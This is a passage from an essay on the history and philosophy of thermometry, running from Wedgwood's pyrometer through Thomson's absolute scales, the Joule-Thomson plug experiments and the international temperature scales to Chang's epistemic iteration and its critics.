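Chang replies that people already had some idea of temperature in a kiln before anyone could measure it. They knew that some fires were hotter than others and that a hotter fire melts things a cooler one cannot. This is why Wedgwood wanted to connect his scale to Fahrenheit's. Chang therefore argues that an extended scale should conform to whatever meaning the concept already has in the new range and agree with the old scale where the two overlap.

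The first condition is weak, but it can still reveal errors. Wedgwood's readings put the melting point of copper one degree below that of silver, although silver melts first. Heating the two metals side by side would have shown this without a temperature scale. But one degree on his gauge is a tiny difference, and he had found that the heat in a small furnace can vary greatly within a few inches.

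The second condition is necessary but not sufficient. Wedgwood's silver matched the mercury scale to within about one per cent at both points where he could test it. Beyond those points he relied on a single chain of comparisons, from mercury to silver to clay, and had no other way to detect an error in it. Chang compares this chain to a bridge of "three twisted planks held together with a few nails here and there". Chang therefore looks for several extensions that agree with the old scale within its range and with each other beyond it. He calls this mutual grounding, because each method supports the others although none is secure alone.

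Several methods can also agree because they share an error. Gmelin's observers are the simplest example. Their readings across Siberia supported each other, but if they all used mercury thermometers, the mercury would have frozen in all of them. More mercury thermometers would only have made Watson more confident in the wrong answer, and a single alcohol thermometer would have been a better check than a dozen of them.

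Using different physical effects helps, but the instruments can still share an error. Pouillet's thermocouple and alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree on the freezing point of mercury, but all their readings were about 1 to 2 degrees below the modern value of −38.8 °C. He had compared the thermocouple with his air thermometer in the dry-ice paste. If he also used the air thermometer to set the scale of the others, any error in it would have passed to all of them, and they would still have agreed.

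Two methods can share an error even when neither was used to calibrate the other. Metals expand more per degree when hot, and their specific heats also rise. A metal pyrometer and a calorimeter therefore both tend to read too high, although they depend on different assumptions. Suppose that the average specific heat of iron between freezing and 2,800 °F is 40 per cent above its value near freezing. An experimenter who assumes that it is constant will calculate about 3,900 °F for iron that is actually at 2,800. Errors of this size did occur. In NYU's table, two methods give 3,988 and 3,902 °F for the melting point of soft iron, about 2 per cent apart, but the modern value is between 2,700 and 2,900.

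Agreement between two methods is more convincing when they would be expected to err in opposite directions. Very hot objects lose heat faster than they would if the rate were proportional to the difference in temperature between them and their surroundings. An experimenter who assumes proportionality and works back from a cooling time will therefore get a starting temperature that is too low, while calorimetry that assumes a constant specific heat gives one that is too high. If these are the only serious errors, the true temperature lies between the two results, and neither can be wrong by more than the difference between them.

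## Absolute temperature, 1848 to 2019

Regnault had found thermometers that agreed with each other, but he had no reason to treat equal expansions of air as equal steps of temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took up this problem as a young professor in Glasgow. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he thought that Regnault had solved the practical side as completely as anyone could wish, but that the theory was in a worse state. A scale could not be based on equal additions of heat because specific heats vary, and the air thermometer provided only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

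Thomson wanted a degree that meant the same thing whatever substance the thermometer contained. He called such a scale absolute, and explained in a footnote of 1854 that it was defined "without reference to effects experienced by any particular kind of matter", though the word now suggests a scale that starts at absolute zero. He based the scale on a theory of steam engines.

### Carnot's ideal engine

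The French engineer Sadi Carnot had published the theory in 1824. A steam engine takes in heat at the boiler and gives out heat at the condenser. Carnot compared this to a water wheel, which does work as water falls to a lower level. He asked how much work an engine with no waste could get from a given amount of heat.

His ideal engine is a cylinder of air, or of any other substance, closed by a piston. It works in four stages.

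1. The cylinder touches a hot body. The air expands slowly, taking in heat and staying at the temperature of the hot body.
2. Insulation stops the flow of heat. The air goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of a cold body.
3. The cylinder touches the cold body. The piston slowly compresses the air, which gives out heat and stays at the lower temperature.
4. With the insulation back in place, further compression warms the air until it returns to its original state.

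The air pushes harder on the piston while expanding than while being compressed, so the cycle produces work. Each stage is slow and frictionless, so the cycle can also run backwards, using the same amount of work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one.

Carnot could then show that the choice of substance makes no difference. Suppose a reversible air engine got more work from each unit of heat than a reversible steam engine between the same two temperatures. An engineer could use the air engine to drive the steam engine backwards, so that the steam engine returned to the boiler all the heat the air engine took out. Some work would be left over even though the boiler had lost no heat, and the engineer could repeat this for ever. Carnot considered this impossible. The work a reversible engine gets from a unit of heat must therefore depend only on the two temperatures.

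### The scale of 1848

Thomson used this result to define what makes degrees equal. On his first scale, a unit of heat that passes through an ideal engine from one body to another one degree cooler yields the same work at any temperature, whether near the freezing point of water or in a furnace.

The degrees of the air thermometer fail this test, because a unit of heat that drops one degree yields less work at higher temperatures. By modern values, a kilocalorie yields about 1.56 metre-kilograms per degree just above the freezing point of water (enough to lift 1.56 kilograms by a metre) and about 1.15 just below the boiling point. Thomson could not run an ideal engine to measure this, so he calculated it from Regnault's data on the pressure and latent heat of steam. Regnault had not yet published the density of steam, so Thomson estimated it from the ordinary gas laws. William Steele, a Cambridge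 student, calculated the conversion between the air thermometer and Thomson's scale for every degree from 0 to 230, with the two scales set to agree at 0 and 100.

Thomson added up the first hundred values and got 135.7 metre-kilograms of work for a unit of heat that passes from boiling water to melting ice. This sum is valid only if all the heat reaches the ice, as all the water that turns a wheel reaches the bottom. Thomson wrote that converting heat into work was "probably impossible", though he noted that James Joule, who had measured the heat produced by friction, disagreed.

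### The scale of 1854

Joule was right that an engine uses up some of the heat it takes in. According to *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics*, the German physicist Rudolf Clausius was the first to clearly reject the conservation of heat while keeping Carnot's theorem, and Thomson did the same in 1851. The argument about the two engines needed only a small repair. The leftover work would now come from heat drawn out of the cold body, and both men adopted axioms that ruled this out.

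If Q1 is the heat an ideal engine takes in and Q2 the heat it gives out, the work is the difference, Q1 − Q2. The second definition uses the two amounts of heat directly. Joule and Thomson, in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1854), made the two temperatures proportional to them:

T1 / T2 = Q1 / Q2.

The share of the heat that becomes work, called the efficiency, is then

(Q1 − Q2) / Q1 = 1 − T2/T1.

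An ideal engine running between boiling water at 373.15 kelvins and melting ice at 273.15 kelvins takes in 373.15 units of heat for every 273.15 it gives out, so its efficiency is 26.8 per cent. The definition fixes the ratio of any two temperatures, but somebody still has to choose the size of a degree.

### One scale is the logarithm of the other

The two definitions give different numbers. Over each degree of the 1848 scale, an ideal engine turns the same share of its heat into work. By the formula for efficiency, T2/T1 must then be the same for every such degree, so going up one degree always multiplies T by the same factor. A hundred of these steps lead from 273.15 to 373.15 kelvins, which makes the factor about 1.00312. A quantity that rises by equal steps while another rises by equal factors is a logarithm of it. If θ is the temperature on the 1848 scale,

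θ = 100 × ln(T / 273.15) / ln(373.15 / 273.15).

| Celsius | Kelvin (1854 definition) | 1848 definition |
|---|---|---|
| −272.15 | 1 | −1,798 |
| −200 | 73.15 | −422 |
| −100 | 173.15 | −146 |
| 0 | 273.15 | 0 |
| 50 | 323.15 | 53.9 |
| 100 | 373.15 | 100 |
| 200 | 473.15 | 176 |
| 1,000 | 1,273.15 | 493 |

The two scales rank all bodies in the same order, but intervals that are equal on one are unequal on the other. Warming water from 0 to 50 °C raises its temperature by as many kelvins as warming it from 50 to 100 °C, but on the earlier scale the first rise is 53.9 degrees and the second is 46.1. This gap is larger than any that De Luc found between mercury and his calculated temperatures.

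The scales of 1848 and 1854 also differ in whether they have a lowest temperature. In the century and a half before Thomson, several people had calculated the temperature at which a cooling gas would have no volume or no pressure left if either kept falling at the usual rate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts their estimates between −240 and −273 °C. Thomson's 1848 paper includes the figure of −273, but only as a point on the air thermometer. On his own scale, the temperature falls by another 222 degrees each time T halves, so it has no lower limit. He wrote that −273 on the air thermometer could not be reached "at any finite temperature, however low". The 1854 scale puts the same limit at zero. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) points out that Thomson's original idea of an absolute scale therefore did not involve a lowest number.

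Neither scale refers to a particular substance. Carnot's theorem ruled out mercury and air as the basis of the definition, but it left open which intervals are equal. As Joule and Thomson wrote, temperature could be any function of the work an ideal engine gets per degree. Joule had suggested in a letter of December 1848 that this work was inversely proportional to the temperature measured from the zero of the air thermometer, and their experiments very nearly confirmed this. The 1854 definition therefore gave almost the same numbers as existing thermometers. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) stresses that this choice also makes the theory's formulas simplest. Both are good reasons for choosing a scale, but neither shows that the logarithmic one is false, so Mach was right to that extent.

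*Do We Know What the Temperature Is?* (Mareš, 2016) links the 1848 definition to a different meaning of "heat". In an ideal engine Q1/T1 equals Q2/T2, and physicists call this ratio entropy. It passes through the engine undiminished, as Carnot believed heat did, and the work equals the entropy multiplied by the drop in temperature, T1 − T2. If the "unit of heat" in Thomson's first definition is a unit of entropy, equal work per degree gives the kelvin scale without a logarithm. Mareš thinks physicists made temperature harder to understand by identifying heat with energy instead. Few physicists would give up that identification, and Thomson certainly measured heat as calorimeters do, by the water it warms or the ice it melts. But the point explains why the comparison with a water wheel worked so well, even though entropy, not heat, passes through the engine undiminished.

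### The porous plug

Nobody can build an ideal engine, because it would have to run infinitely slowly, without friction or heat leakage. Thomson's definition alone was therefore not enough to mark a thermometer. He needed a measurable effect that the theory connected with T.

He and Joule used the temperature change that occurs when a gas seeps through a narrow passage from high pressure to low. They pumped air through a long coil of copper pipe in a water bath, which brought it to a steady temperature, and then forced it through a plug of cotton wool or silk, which in one series was a rolled-up handkerchief. A thermometer beyond the plug showed whether the air had warmed or cooled. The readings fluctuated for so long after any change in pressure that the two men ran the pump for an hour and a half or two hours before recording anything.

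The air cooled slightly, by 1.11 °C when its pressure fell from 79 pounds per square inch to the atmospheric 15. They settled on a cooling of 0.0176 °C for each pound per square inch of pressure drop. Carbon dioxide cooled almost five times as much.

From the conservation of energy and Carnot's theorem, Thomson had derived what the cooling should be. In modern form, for each unit of pressure the gas loses,

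cooling = (T × dV/dT − V) / JK.

V is the volume of a pound of the gas, dV/dT is how much that volume grows per degree at constant pressure, K is the specific heat, and J converts units of heat into units of work.

If a gas left the plug exactly as warm as it entered, whatever the temperature of the bath, the bracket would be zero, which is possible only if V is proportional to T. A thermometer filled with this gas and kept at constant pressure would show absolute temperature without correction. An experimenter needs only a thermoscope to find out that two temperatures are equal. Because a tested theory linked this observation to the spacing of degrees, experimenters could for the first time use an instrument that only orders temperatures to find out which thermometer had equal degrees.

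If the rival maker who engraved t²/100 on his thermometers claimed that his numbers, counted from some suitable zero, were absolute temperatures in the sense of 1854, he could use the formula to predict how air's temperature would change in the plug. He could choose a zero for which the formula predicted no change at 50 °C, but it would then predict that air at 100 °C warmed by about 50 degrees for every atmosphere of pressure it lost. Joule and Thomson found that it cooled by a fraction of a degree. He could still prefer his scale, as one may prefer the logarithmic one, but he could not claim that it satisfied Thomson's definition.

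Real air does cool a little, so the air thermometer is not quite exact. To find its error, Joule and Thomson had to measure the cooling in degrees. They used mercury thermometers marked in ordinary Centigrade degrees, whose accepted standard was the air thermometer, so their measurement relied on the same scale whose error they were trying to find.

### One turn of the circle

In Part IV of the series, published in 1862, Joule and Thomson reported new trials with a smaller plug. They also lengthened the pipe in the bath from 35 to 60 feet, because they suspected that the air in earlier hot trials had not fully reached the temperature of the water. Their figures are good enough to work through the argument once.

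1. **Measure the cooling in existing degrees.** At 0 °C the air cooled by 0.92 degrees for each 100 inches of mercury, or about 0.275 degrees per atmosphere. At 92.8 °C it cooled by only 0.51. The effect fell off as 1/T².
2. **Work out how far air departs from an ideal gas.** With this cooling in the formula, the pressure of ordinary air in a sealed bulb comes out about 0.12 per cent below that of an ideal gas at the freezing point of water and 0.06 per cent below it at the boiling point.
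3. **Find the error of the thermometer.** If an ideal gas has a pressure of 1 at the freezing point, air has pressures of 0.998842 at the freezing point, 1.145135 at a true 40 degrees above it and 1.364515 at a true 100. The two-point formula turns the middle pressure into a reading of 40.0065. The air thermometer is 0.0065 degrees too high there.
4. **Correct the degrees used in the first step.** Near the freezing point, the air thermometer rises by 1.0003 of its own degrees for each true degree. The cooling of 0.92 was therefore really 0.9197.
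5. **Repeat the calculation.** The smaller cooling changes the error at 40 degrees by about two millionths of a degree.

A third round would make no difference that any thermometer could register. The circularity matters so little because the faulty degrees affect only a small correction. If the degrees in the first step had been wrong by one per cent, the cooling and the correction of 0.0065 would also have been wrong by one per cent, an error in the correction of less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. Joule and Thomson made a similar point about specific heat, for which they said a "comparatively very rough approximation" was enough.

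Ordinary experimental error mattered far more. In eight trials with the bath between 4 and 9 °C, the cooling per 100 inches of mercury ranged from 0.85 to 0.90 degrees. In six trials at about 90 °C and above, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.62.

The estimated errors of the air thermometer also shrank between the two papers. The 1854 column below comes from Joule and Thomson's table for Regnault's constant-volume air thermometer. The 1862 column is calculated from their later formula.

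| True temperature above freezing | Error found in 1854 | Error implied in 1862 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +0.040 | +0.006 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.180 | −0.036 |
| 300 | −0.409 | −0.089 |

This improvement came from better data, since repeating the calculation with corrected degrees would have had almost no effect. In 1854 Joule and Thomson had good measurements of the cooling only near 17 °C, and they combined these with Regnault's results on the compression and expansion of air. In 1862 they concluded that those data could not all be correct. The law they derived from the cooling measurements alone was also much simpler.

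The method made at least one number less accurate. In 1854 Joule and Thomson needed the absolute temperature of melting ice. The expansion of air, uncorrected, gave 272.85. Their correction raised this to 273.68, and they adopted 273.7, which they thought was accurate to two or three tenths of a degree. The modern figure is 273.15, so the uncorrected value was closer. They had reason to doubt the correction, because another formula for the pressure of air, applied to the same eight experiments, had given −0.03 instead of +0.83. They kept 273.7 in 1862.

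Their formula also assumed that gases obey Boyle's law (at a fixed temperature, pressure is inversely proportional to volume) ever more exactly at high temperatures, which their trials had not reached. Thomson called this assumption "certainly false" in a note added in 1879, but it had little effect on the result. At 1,000 °C, ten times the highest Celsius temperature in their trials, the 1862 formula gives an error of about 0.60 degrees for the constant-volume air thermometer, compared with the 0.63 in *T Falls Apart*.

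Regnault had already rejected gases such as sulphur dioxide, which depart much further from ideal behaviour. With one of those gases, the first correction would have been larger and later ones would have mattered more. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits Joule and Thomson with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with the thermodynamic scale. After that, physicists could treat an air thermometer as an approximate measure of T with a known error. Later they also compared readings at several pressures and calculated what the reading would be at zero pressure, where real gases behave like the ideal one. Mareš describes a graphical method for this by the French chemist Daniel Berthelot.

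### Callendar's platinum thermometer

A gas thermometer is large, slow and difficult to use. For everyday precision work, laboratories needed something they could check against a gas thermometer once and then trust.

In 1887 Hugh Callendar, working at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, proposed measuring temperature with a coil of platinum wire, whose electrical resistance rises as it gets hotter. William Siemens had already sold pyrometers based on this effect, but their resistance drifted after strong heating. Callendar showed that the wire stays reliable if it is pure and its mounting neither strains nor contaminates it.

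He put resistance in place of volume in the two-point formula and called the result, p, the "platinum temperature". He then compared p with the air thermometer and found that the difference follows a simple curve,

t − p = δ (t/100) (t/100 − 1).

For good platinum, δ is about 1.5. At 50 °C the wire reads about 50.4, and at the boiling point of sulphur, near 444.5 °C, it reads only about 421.5. Platinum would therefore have been a poor basis for defining temperature, but this hardly mattered once Callendar knew the curve. The user needs a third fixed point, such as boiling sulphur, to find δ for a particular wire. Because t appears on both sides of the formula, the user can solve it by starting with t = p and repeatedly putting the answer back in. Starting from 421.5, this gives 441.9, 444.2 and then 444.5.

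### The international scales

In 1927 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the treaty body that governs the metric system, adopted an international temperature scale built in this way. The scale assigned temperatures, based on the best gas thermometry, to six fixed points, from the boiling point of oxygen to the freezing point of gold. It also prescribed instruments and formulas for measuring temperatures between these points. Laboratories used a platinum resistance thermometer up to 660 °C, a thermocouple from there to the gold point, and above that an optical instrument that measures temperature from the brightness of an object's glow.

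The scale was a procedure for approximating T. Its designers expected revisions, which followed in 1948, 1968 and 1990. These are the values in °C that successive versions assigned to three points.

| Version | Boiling water | Freezing silver | Freezing gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 100 | 960.5 | 1,063 |
| 1948 | 100 | 960.8 | 1,063 |
| 1968 | 100 | 961.93 | 1,064.43 |
| 1990 | 99.974 | 961.78 | 1,064.18 |

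The values assigned to the freezing points of silver and gold rose by more than a degree in 1968 and fell slightly in 1990, although silver froze at the same temperature throughout. Metrologists could call the earlier value for silver, 960.5 °C, an error because they had a definition of temperature that did not depend on the scale, and instruments that could measure it more accurately.

The current version, ITS-90, runs from 0.65 kelvins upwards. A platinum thermometer covers the range from 13.8 kelvins to the freezing point of silver. Near room temperature, ITS-90 differs from thermodynamic temperature by a few thousandths of a degree.

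### Why water no longer boils at 100 °C

The change in the first column followed from a decision that Joule and Thomson had recommended a century earlier. Thomson's ratio of heats requires only one fixed point, because the other end of the scale is absolute zero. In 1854 Joule and Thomson wrote that one could assign a number to melting ice and derive every other temperature from it. They called this "far preferable in the abstract" and said it "must be adopted ultimately", but nobody yet knew the absolute temperature of melting ice well enough, so for the time being they kept two fixed points, 100 degrees apart. Once that temperature was known to within about a tenth of a degree, physicists could fix it by definition and measure how far the interval to the boiling point differed from 100 degrees.

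The General Conference did almost exactly this in 1954. It defined the triple point of water, the only temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour can exist together, as 273.16 kelvins. The triple point does not depend on the weather, because the three forms coexist at only one pressure. According to Mareš, it can be reproduced to better than a ten-thousandth of a degree. The committee of 1777 had agreed on the boiling point to within a quarter of a degree Fahrenheit.

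Metrologists now had to measure the boiling point of water at standard pressure. The practical scale of 1968 still listed it as 100 °C, but gas thermometry in the following decade put it a few hundredths of a degree lower, and on ITS-90 it is about 99.974 °C. If metrologists had kept both of the old anchors, they could not have found this difference, and would instead have found that ice melts at about 273.22 on the absolute scale. The boiling point served as an anchor for more than two centuries, until the thermometry built on it became good enough to replace it.

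### The kelvin since 2019

The 1954 definition still tied the size of the kelvin to a particular substance, water. The proportions of heavier and lighter forms of hydrogen and oxygen in water vary slightly from place to place, so the size of the kelvin depended on which water was used. Metrologists therefore had to specify a standard mixture.

The current definition of the kelvin, which took effect on 20 May 2019, fixes the Boltzmann constant, k, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This constant converts temperature into energy. For example, the average kinetic energy of an atom in a monatomic ideal gas at temperature T is (3/2)kT. Thomson's ratio still defines what it means for one temperature to be twice another, and the constant now sets the size of the unit.

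To choose the number, laboratories first had to measure k on the old scale. The most precise method uses the speed of sound in argon or helium, which depends on k, the temperature and the mass of the atoms. Experimenters kept the gas at the triple point of water, defined as 273.16 kelvins, measured the speed at several pressures, and calculated what it would be at zero pressure. Other groups used the electrical noise in a resistor or helium's response to an electric field. The committee in charge required at least two fundamentally different methods to agree before it would recommend the change.

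In 2016 Mareš called the evidence for equating thermodynamic temperature with the temperature defined by counting the states of particles "incomplete and even controversial". The measurements of k are good evidence that the two are equal, at least for ordinary matter near room temperature. Experiments with sound waves and with electrical noise gave the same value of k to within a few parts in a million, though the two phenomena have little in common apart from the theory that connects both with kT.

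Before 2019 the temperature of the triple point of water was exact by definition, and the Boltzmann constant k had an uncertainty of about four parts in ten million. The new definition made k exact and moved that uncertainty to the triple point, which is now 273.1600 kelvins, give or take about 0.0001. Thermometers did not need new markings, and laboratories still calibrate them on ITS-90.

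## Epistemic iteration: Chang's account and its critics

Every standard in the history of thermometry later needed correcting, and people found its errors with instruments that depended on it. People trusted thermoscopes because they agreed with touch, then used thermoscopes to correct touch. Joule and Thomson measured the error of the air thermometer in that thermometer's own degrees. Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac, 2019) quotes his definition of it as a process that creates "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one" to better achieve certain epistemic goals.

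In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang says he arrived at epistemic iteration because he was stuck on the problem of nomic measurement. His solution was that people could start with a thermometer they couldn't prove was accurate, use it to study heat, and then correct it with what they had learned.

Chang's principle of respect tells investigators to start iterating from a system that people already accept and to keep as much of it as they plausibly can. One reason is that an inherited standard already has some practical use. Another is that it shows what the new instrument is meant to measure. If the liquid in a sealed tube had risen and fallen with the phases of the moon, nobody would have taken the tube for an indicator of hot and cold, however regular its motion. Granados Mateo calls the process both conservative and revisionary. His example is Cavendish, whose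 unproved assumption about very cold mercury extended what people already knew about mercury at ordinary temperatures.

### Enrichment and self-correction

Chang distinguishes two ways a later stage can improve on an earlier one. One is enrichment, in which the original system "is not negated but refined", as NYU's slides quote him. A maker who turns a thermoscope into a thermometer keeps its ordering of hot and cold things and adds a claim about the size of the differences. An experimenter who builds a pyrometer for kilns can leave every reading below the boiling point of mercury unchanged.

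In self-correction, people use a system to find out that part of it is wrong. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* mention Chang's illustration, a pair of scratched glasses. A short-sighted man who takes his glasses off to inspect them cannot see the scratches. He can see them if he puts the glasses on and looks in a mirror, because the scratches blur his view only slightly. Similarly, a small error in their thermometers' degrees made only a small difference to the correction Joule and Thomson were calculating.

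The comparison also suggests which errors self-correction will miss. If the lenses had a faint green tint, everything in the mirror would look slightly green and the man might never notice. Similarly, testing a mercury thermometer on its own scale would miss uneven expansion of the mercury. People need a second instrument that doesn't share this fault to detect it.

People also need goals to judge whether a new stage is an improvement. NYU's slides give lists of epistemic virtues from four philosophers of science, and only simplicity appears on all four. Thomas Kuhn's list has accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Carl Hempel's includes the prediction of previously unknown phenomena, Bas van Fraassen's includes explanatory power, and William Lycan's includes testability.

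The virtues can conflict. In the 1770s mercury did far better than alcohol in De Luc's mixtures, but alcohol stayed liquid in a Siberian winter. The choice between them depended on whether someone cared more about even expansion or range. The lists include no rule for weighing one virtue against another. Chang does not regard this as a defect, because he thinks people may reasonably develop several systems for different purposes. But whether a change counts as progress can then depend on which virtues someone values most.

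### How it differs from numerical iteration

Chang took the name from mathematics, where iteration means feeding the result of a calculation back in as the next starting point. An old method for finding the square root of 2 works like this. Take any guess x, divide 2 by it, and average the two numbers:

new x = (x + 2/x) / 2.

If x is too small, 2/x is too large, so the average lies closer to the root. The table shows the rule's successive results from a good first guess and from a bad one.

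| Step | Starting from 1 | Starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1.416667 | 2.746078 |
| 3 | 1.414216 | 1.737195 |
| 4 | 1.414214 | 1.444238 |
| 5 | 1.414214 | 1.414526 |
| 6 | 1.414214 | 1.414214 |

One can prove that this must happen. A little algebra shows that

new x − √2 = (x − √2)² / 2x,

so each step squares the error and divides it by twice the guess. An error of 0.0025 shrinks to about 0.000002 in one step.

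Thermometry had none of the features that make this calculation work. Someone calculating the square root of 2 knows that the answer must satisfy x² = 2 and can test any guess by squaring it, but a thermometer maker in 1700 had no equation for true temperature. The calculation also repeats one rule, whereas the step from touch to thermoscope had little in common with the step from Regnault's air thermometer to Thomson's ideal engine. Finally, no theorem guaranteed that successive temperature standards would converge.

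The result may also depend on the starting point, as it can even in arithmetic. From a first guess of −1, the same rule leads to −1.414214, which satisfies x² = 2 just as well. Chang allows that makers who had begun with some other inherited practice might have arrived at a different stable system.

The contrast between epistemic and numerical iteration is less sharp late in the history of thermometry than at its beginning. Once Thomson had defined absolute temperature, he and Joule had a target that did not depend on their thermometers, and they could calculate how much each round of correction would change the result. Callendar's formula for the platinum thermometer has t on both sides and is solved by ordinary numerical iteration. These calculations were possible because two centuries of less orderly work had produced a definition and a thermometer that was already nearly right.

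Chang concedes on The HPS Podcast that he has no precise account of how people get from one stage to the next, for example from a thermoscope without numbers to a numerical thermometer. He thinks the explanation must involve more than people applying what they have learned.

He also says that iteration can fail. Successive stages should converge on something stable enough to build on, and if they don't, people have to find a new starting point. He offers alchemy as a glorious dead end. He has since found epistemic iteration almost everywhere. Users of the electron microscope, for example, first checked it against light microscopes and then trusted it for details too small for those to show. Another of his examples is the concept of the atom, which once meant something indivisible. He wonders whether he sees iteration so widely because it is the tool he has.

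That worry seems justified. If the account treats every success as iteration and every failure as iteration that reached a dead end, it is hard to imagine an episode that would count against it. Wedgwood would also have got little warning from it. He started from the accepted mercury scale and respected it, and others discovered his error only later, with their own pyrometers. Epistemic iteration is more convincing as a description of how knowledge without foundations can improve than as a method for improving it. The NYU study questions also caution against equating it with "the scientific method".

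### Progress without an approach to truth

Chang argues against foundationalism, the view that knowledge must rest on beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. René Descartes wanted such a foundation and, as Chang remarks, had to call on God to guarantee it. Chang prefers an image from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared inquiry to "walking upon a bog". The walker stays where the ground seems to hold until it begins to give way.

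The traditional alternative is coherentism, which holds that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another. The familiar objection is that a set of beliefs can be consistent and still be wrong, as the readings of Gmelin's observers in Siberia were. Chang calls his own view progressive coherentism. He accepts that people judge a measuring practice by standards internal to science, but adds that they can use those standards to compare a new practice with the previous one, and so recognise an improvement without first justifying the whole system.

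Chang declines to define improvement as getting closer to the truth, though many scientists would. NYU's slides quote his reason: even if truth is the ultimate aim of science, "it cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement". Nobody can compare a thermometer reading with the true temperature, so people have to assess progress by things they can observe, such as whether repeated readings agree.

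The argument establishes less than Chang needs. A doctor who can't observe an infection directly may judge a patient's recovery by the fall in her fever, but recovery still means the end of the infection. Similarly, people could recognise progress by precision and consistency even if progress itself means getting closer to the truth. To rule this out, Chang would have to defend the stronger claim, which Isaac quotes from a 2007 paper, that truth as correspondence to reality "is beyond our reach".

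Joule and Thomson's 1854 correction to their figure for melting ice is a useful test of the disagreement, because it moved the figure further from the modern value. At the time, the change looked like progress by most of the standards on Kuhn's list, since it brought the air thermometer into line with a powerful general theory. Chang can say that later physicists found that the new figure fitted worse with other measurements and replaced it. A realist will answer that the figure was already worse in 1854, before anyone knew. Physicists themselves speak about errors this way, and the realist's point is hard to state in the terms of Chang's 2004 account.

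In later work, Chang has tried to recover a notion of truth. In "Realism", a chapter of *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), he presents "activist realism" as a commitment to learn as much as possible about realities, by iterative inquiry and in several directions at once. Another chapter defines a proposition as true to the extent that people can perform operationally coherent activities by relying on it. Chang explains in a conference abstract on the book, also titled *Realism for Realistic People*, that operational coherence means designing activities so that they make sense as plans for achieving their aims.

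On this definition, truth comes in degrees, which seems sensible for a statement like "water boils at 100 °C". It is true enough for cooks and, with the right pot and a barometer, for instrument makers, but anyone who relied on it while heating De Luc's airless water would risk an explosion. Wedgwood's result, "silver melts at 4,717 °F", has little truth on this definition, because nobody could use the Fahrenheit figure consistently with other measurements. His potters could still rely on "silver melts at 28", on his own scale, when they compared two kilns.

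The difficulty is who decides whether an activity is coherent. Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, argues that the notion is ambiguous. For Chang, coherence depends on how the people performing an activity evaluate it, and he leaves them a great deal of freedom. Braun thought his experiments made perfect sense when he reported that mercury had cooled to −352 °F. To say he was mistaken, we have to appeal to something other than his own evaluation, such as Hutchins's two thermometers, which raises the question of why those were a better guide.

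### Isaac's fixed points

Isaac accepts Chang's history and argues that it is compatible with realism about measurement. He claims that two features of successful measurement, convergence and precision, are possible only if the world is stable in ways that do not depend on human interests.

Measurements converge when methods with different theoretical assumptions give the same value. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, the chemist's standard amount of a substance. In the early twentieth century the French physicist Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains suspended in a liquid. Robert Millikan, in the United States, measured the charge of an electron by watching charged drops of oil. A mole of electrons carries about 96,485 coulombs, and by modern figures a single electron carries 1.6022 × 10⁻¹⁹, so a mole contains

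96,485 / (1.6022 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 6.022 × 10²³ particles.

Perrin used Brownian motion as evidence, while Millikan treated it only as noise that disturbed his drops. Physicists also derived Avogadro's constant from the light of hot bodies and the blue of the sky.

Isaac notes that all these methods rely on the assumption that matter consists of particles, so their agreement is not independent evidence for particles. But none of them relies on an assumed value for the constant, and they could easily have produced different values.

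His argument from precision compares measurement with classification. When biologists found that birds were closely related to dinosaurs, they could either expand the category "dinosaur" to include them or leave it unchanged, and neither choice conflicted with the facts. Someone assigning numbers has less freedom, because the distances between numbers are fixed in advance. If water boils at a higher reading in glass than in metal, no redefinition of "boiling" will make the two numbers equal. The experimenter has to find conditions under which the readings agree.

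The strongest case against him is Coordinated Universal Time, which the philosopher Eran Tal studied in 2014. One second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from caesium atoms at absolute zero. No laboratory can keep atoms at absolute zero, so physicists use models to correct their readings. The best caesium clocks are too complex to run all the time, so physicists use them to calibrate simpler atomic clocks. The official time is an average of many clocks, calculated afterwards, with more weight given to clocks that agreed well with earlier averages. Tal concludes that nobody can separate the part of the result's stability that comes from people from the part that comes from nature.

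Isaac replies that the weighting procedure can favour clocks that agree but cannot make them agree. This is a good reply, because if every clock wandered at random, no choice of weights would reveal a group that kept the same time from month to month. The Royal Society's committee faced the same limit when it wrote its rules for steam.

Isaac's claim that successful measurement is "incontrovertible evidence" is harder to accept. He defines precision by repeatability, and a value can be repeatable and wrong. Millikan's best-known figure for the charge of the electron had four digits but was about 0.6 per cent too low, because his value for the viscosity of air was slightly too small. Convergence can also mislead, as when two pyrometric methods agreed on a melting point for soft iron that was far too high. Isaac could reply that other methods disagreed with those two, so the measurements had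 not truly converged. But then people have to judge when they have compared enough methods, the sort of judgement coherentists emphasise.

Isaac also claims more about distances than his argument supports. He holds that measurement reveals fixed points in the world, such as the boiling point of water, and that the pattern of distances between them characterises them completely. But the rival maker's squared-scale thermometers, which would have passed Regnault's test, would converge and grow more precise exactly as ordinary thermometers do.

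Thomson's two absolute scales give different distances between the same temperatures. The gap between the boiling points of water and sulphur is about 345 degrees on the kelvin scale, and the gap between the boiling point of sulphur and the freezing point of silver is about 517. On the 1848 scale the same gaps are about 210 and 174, so which gap is larger depends on the scale. No amount of convergence would determine which scale to use.

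A substantial part of Isaac's position survives. Convergence and precision are good evidence that the boiling points of water and sulphur are stable and that sulphur's is higher. Chang's critics need not concede that these facts are relative to human interests. Determining how far apart the two points are also requires a law that connects temperature with something else and a decision about how to write that law.

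### Agreement as evidence of a common cause

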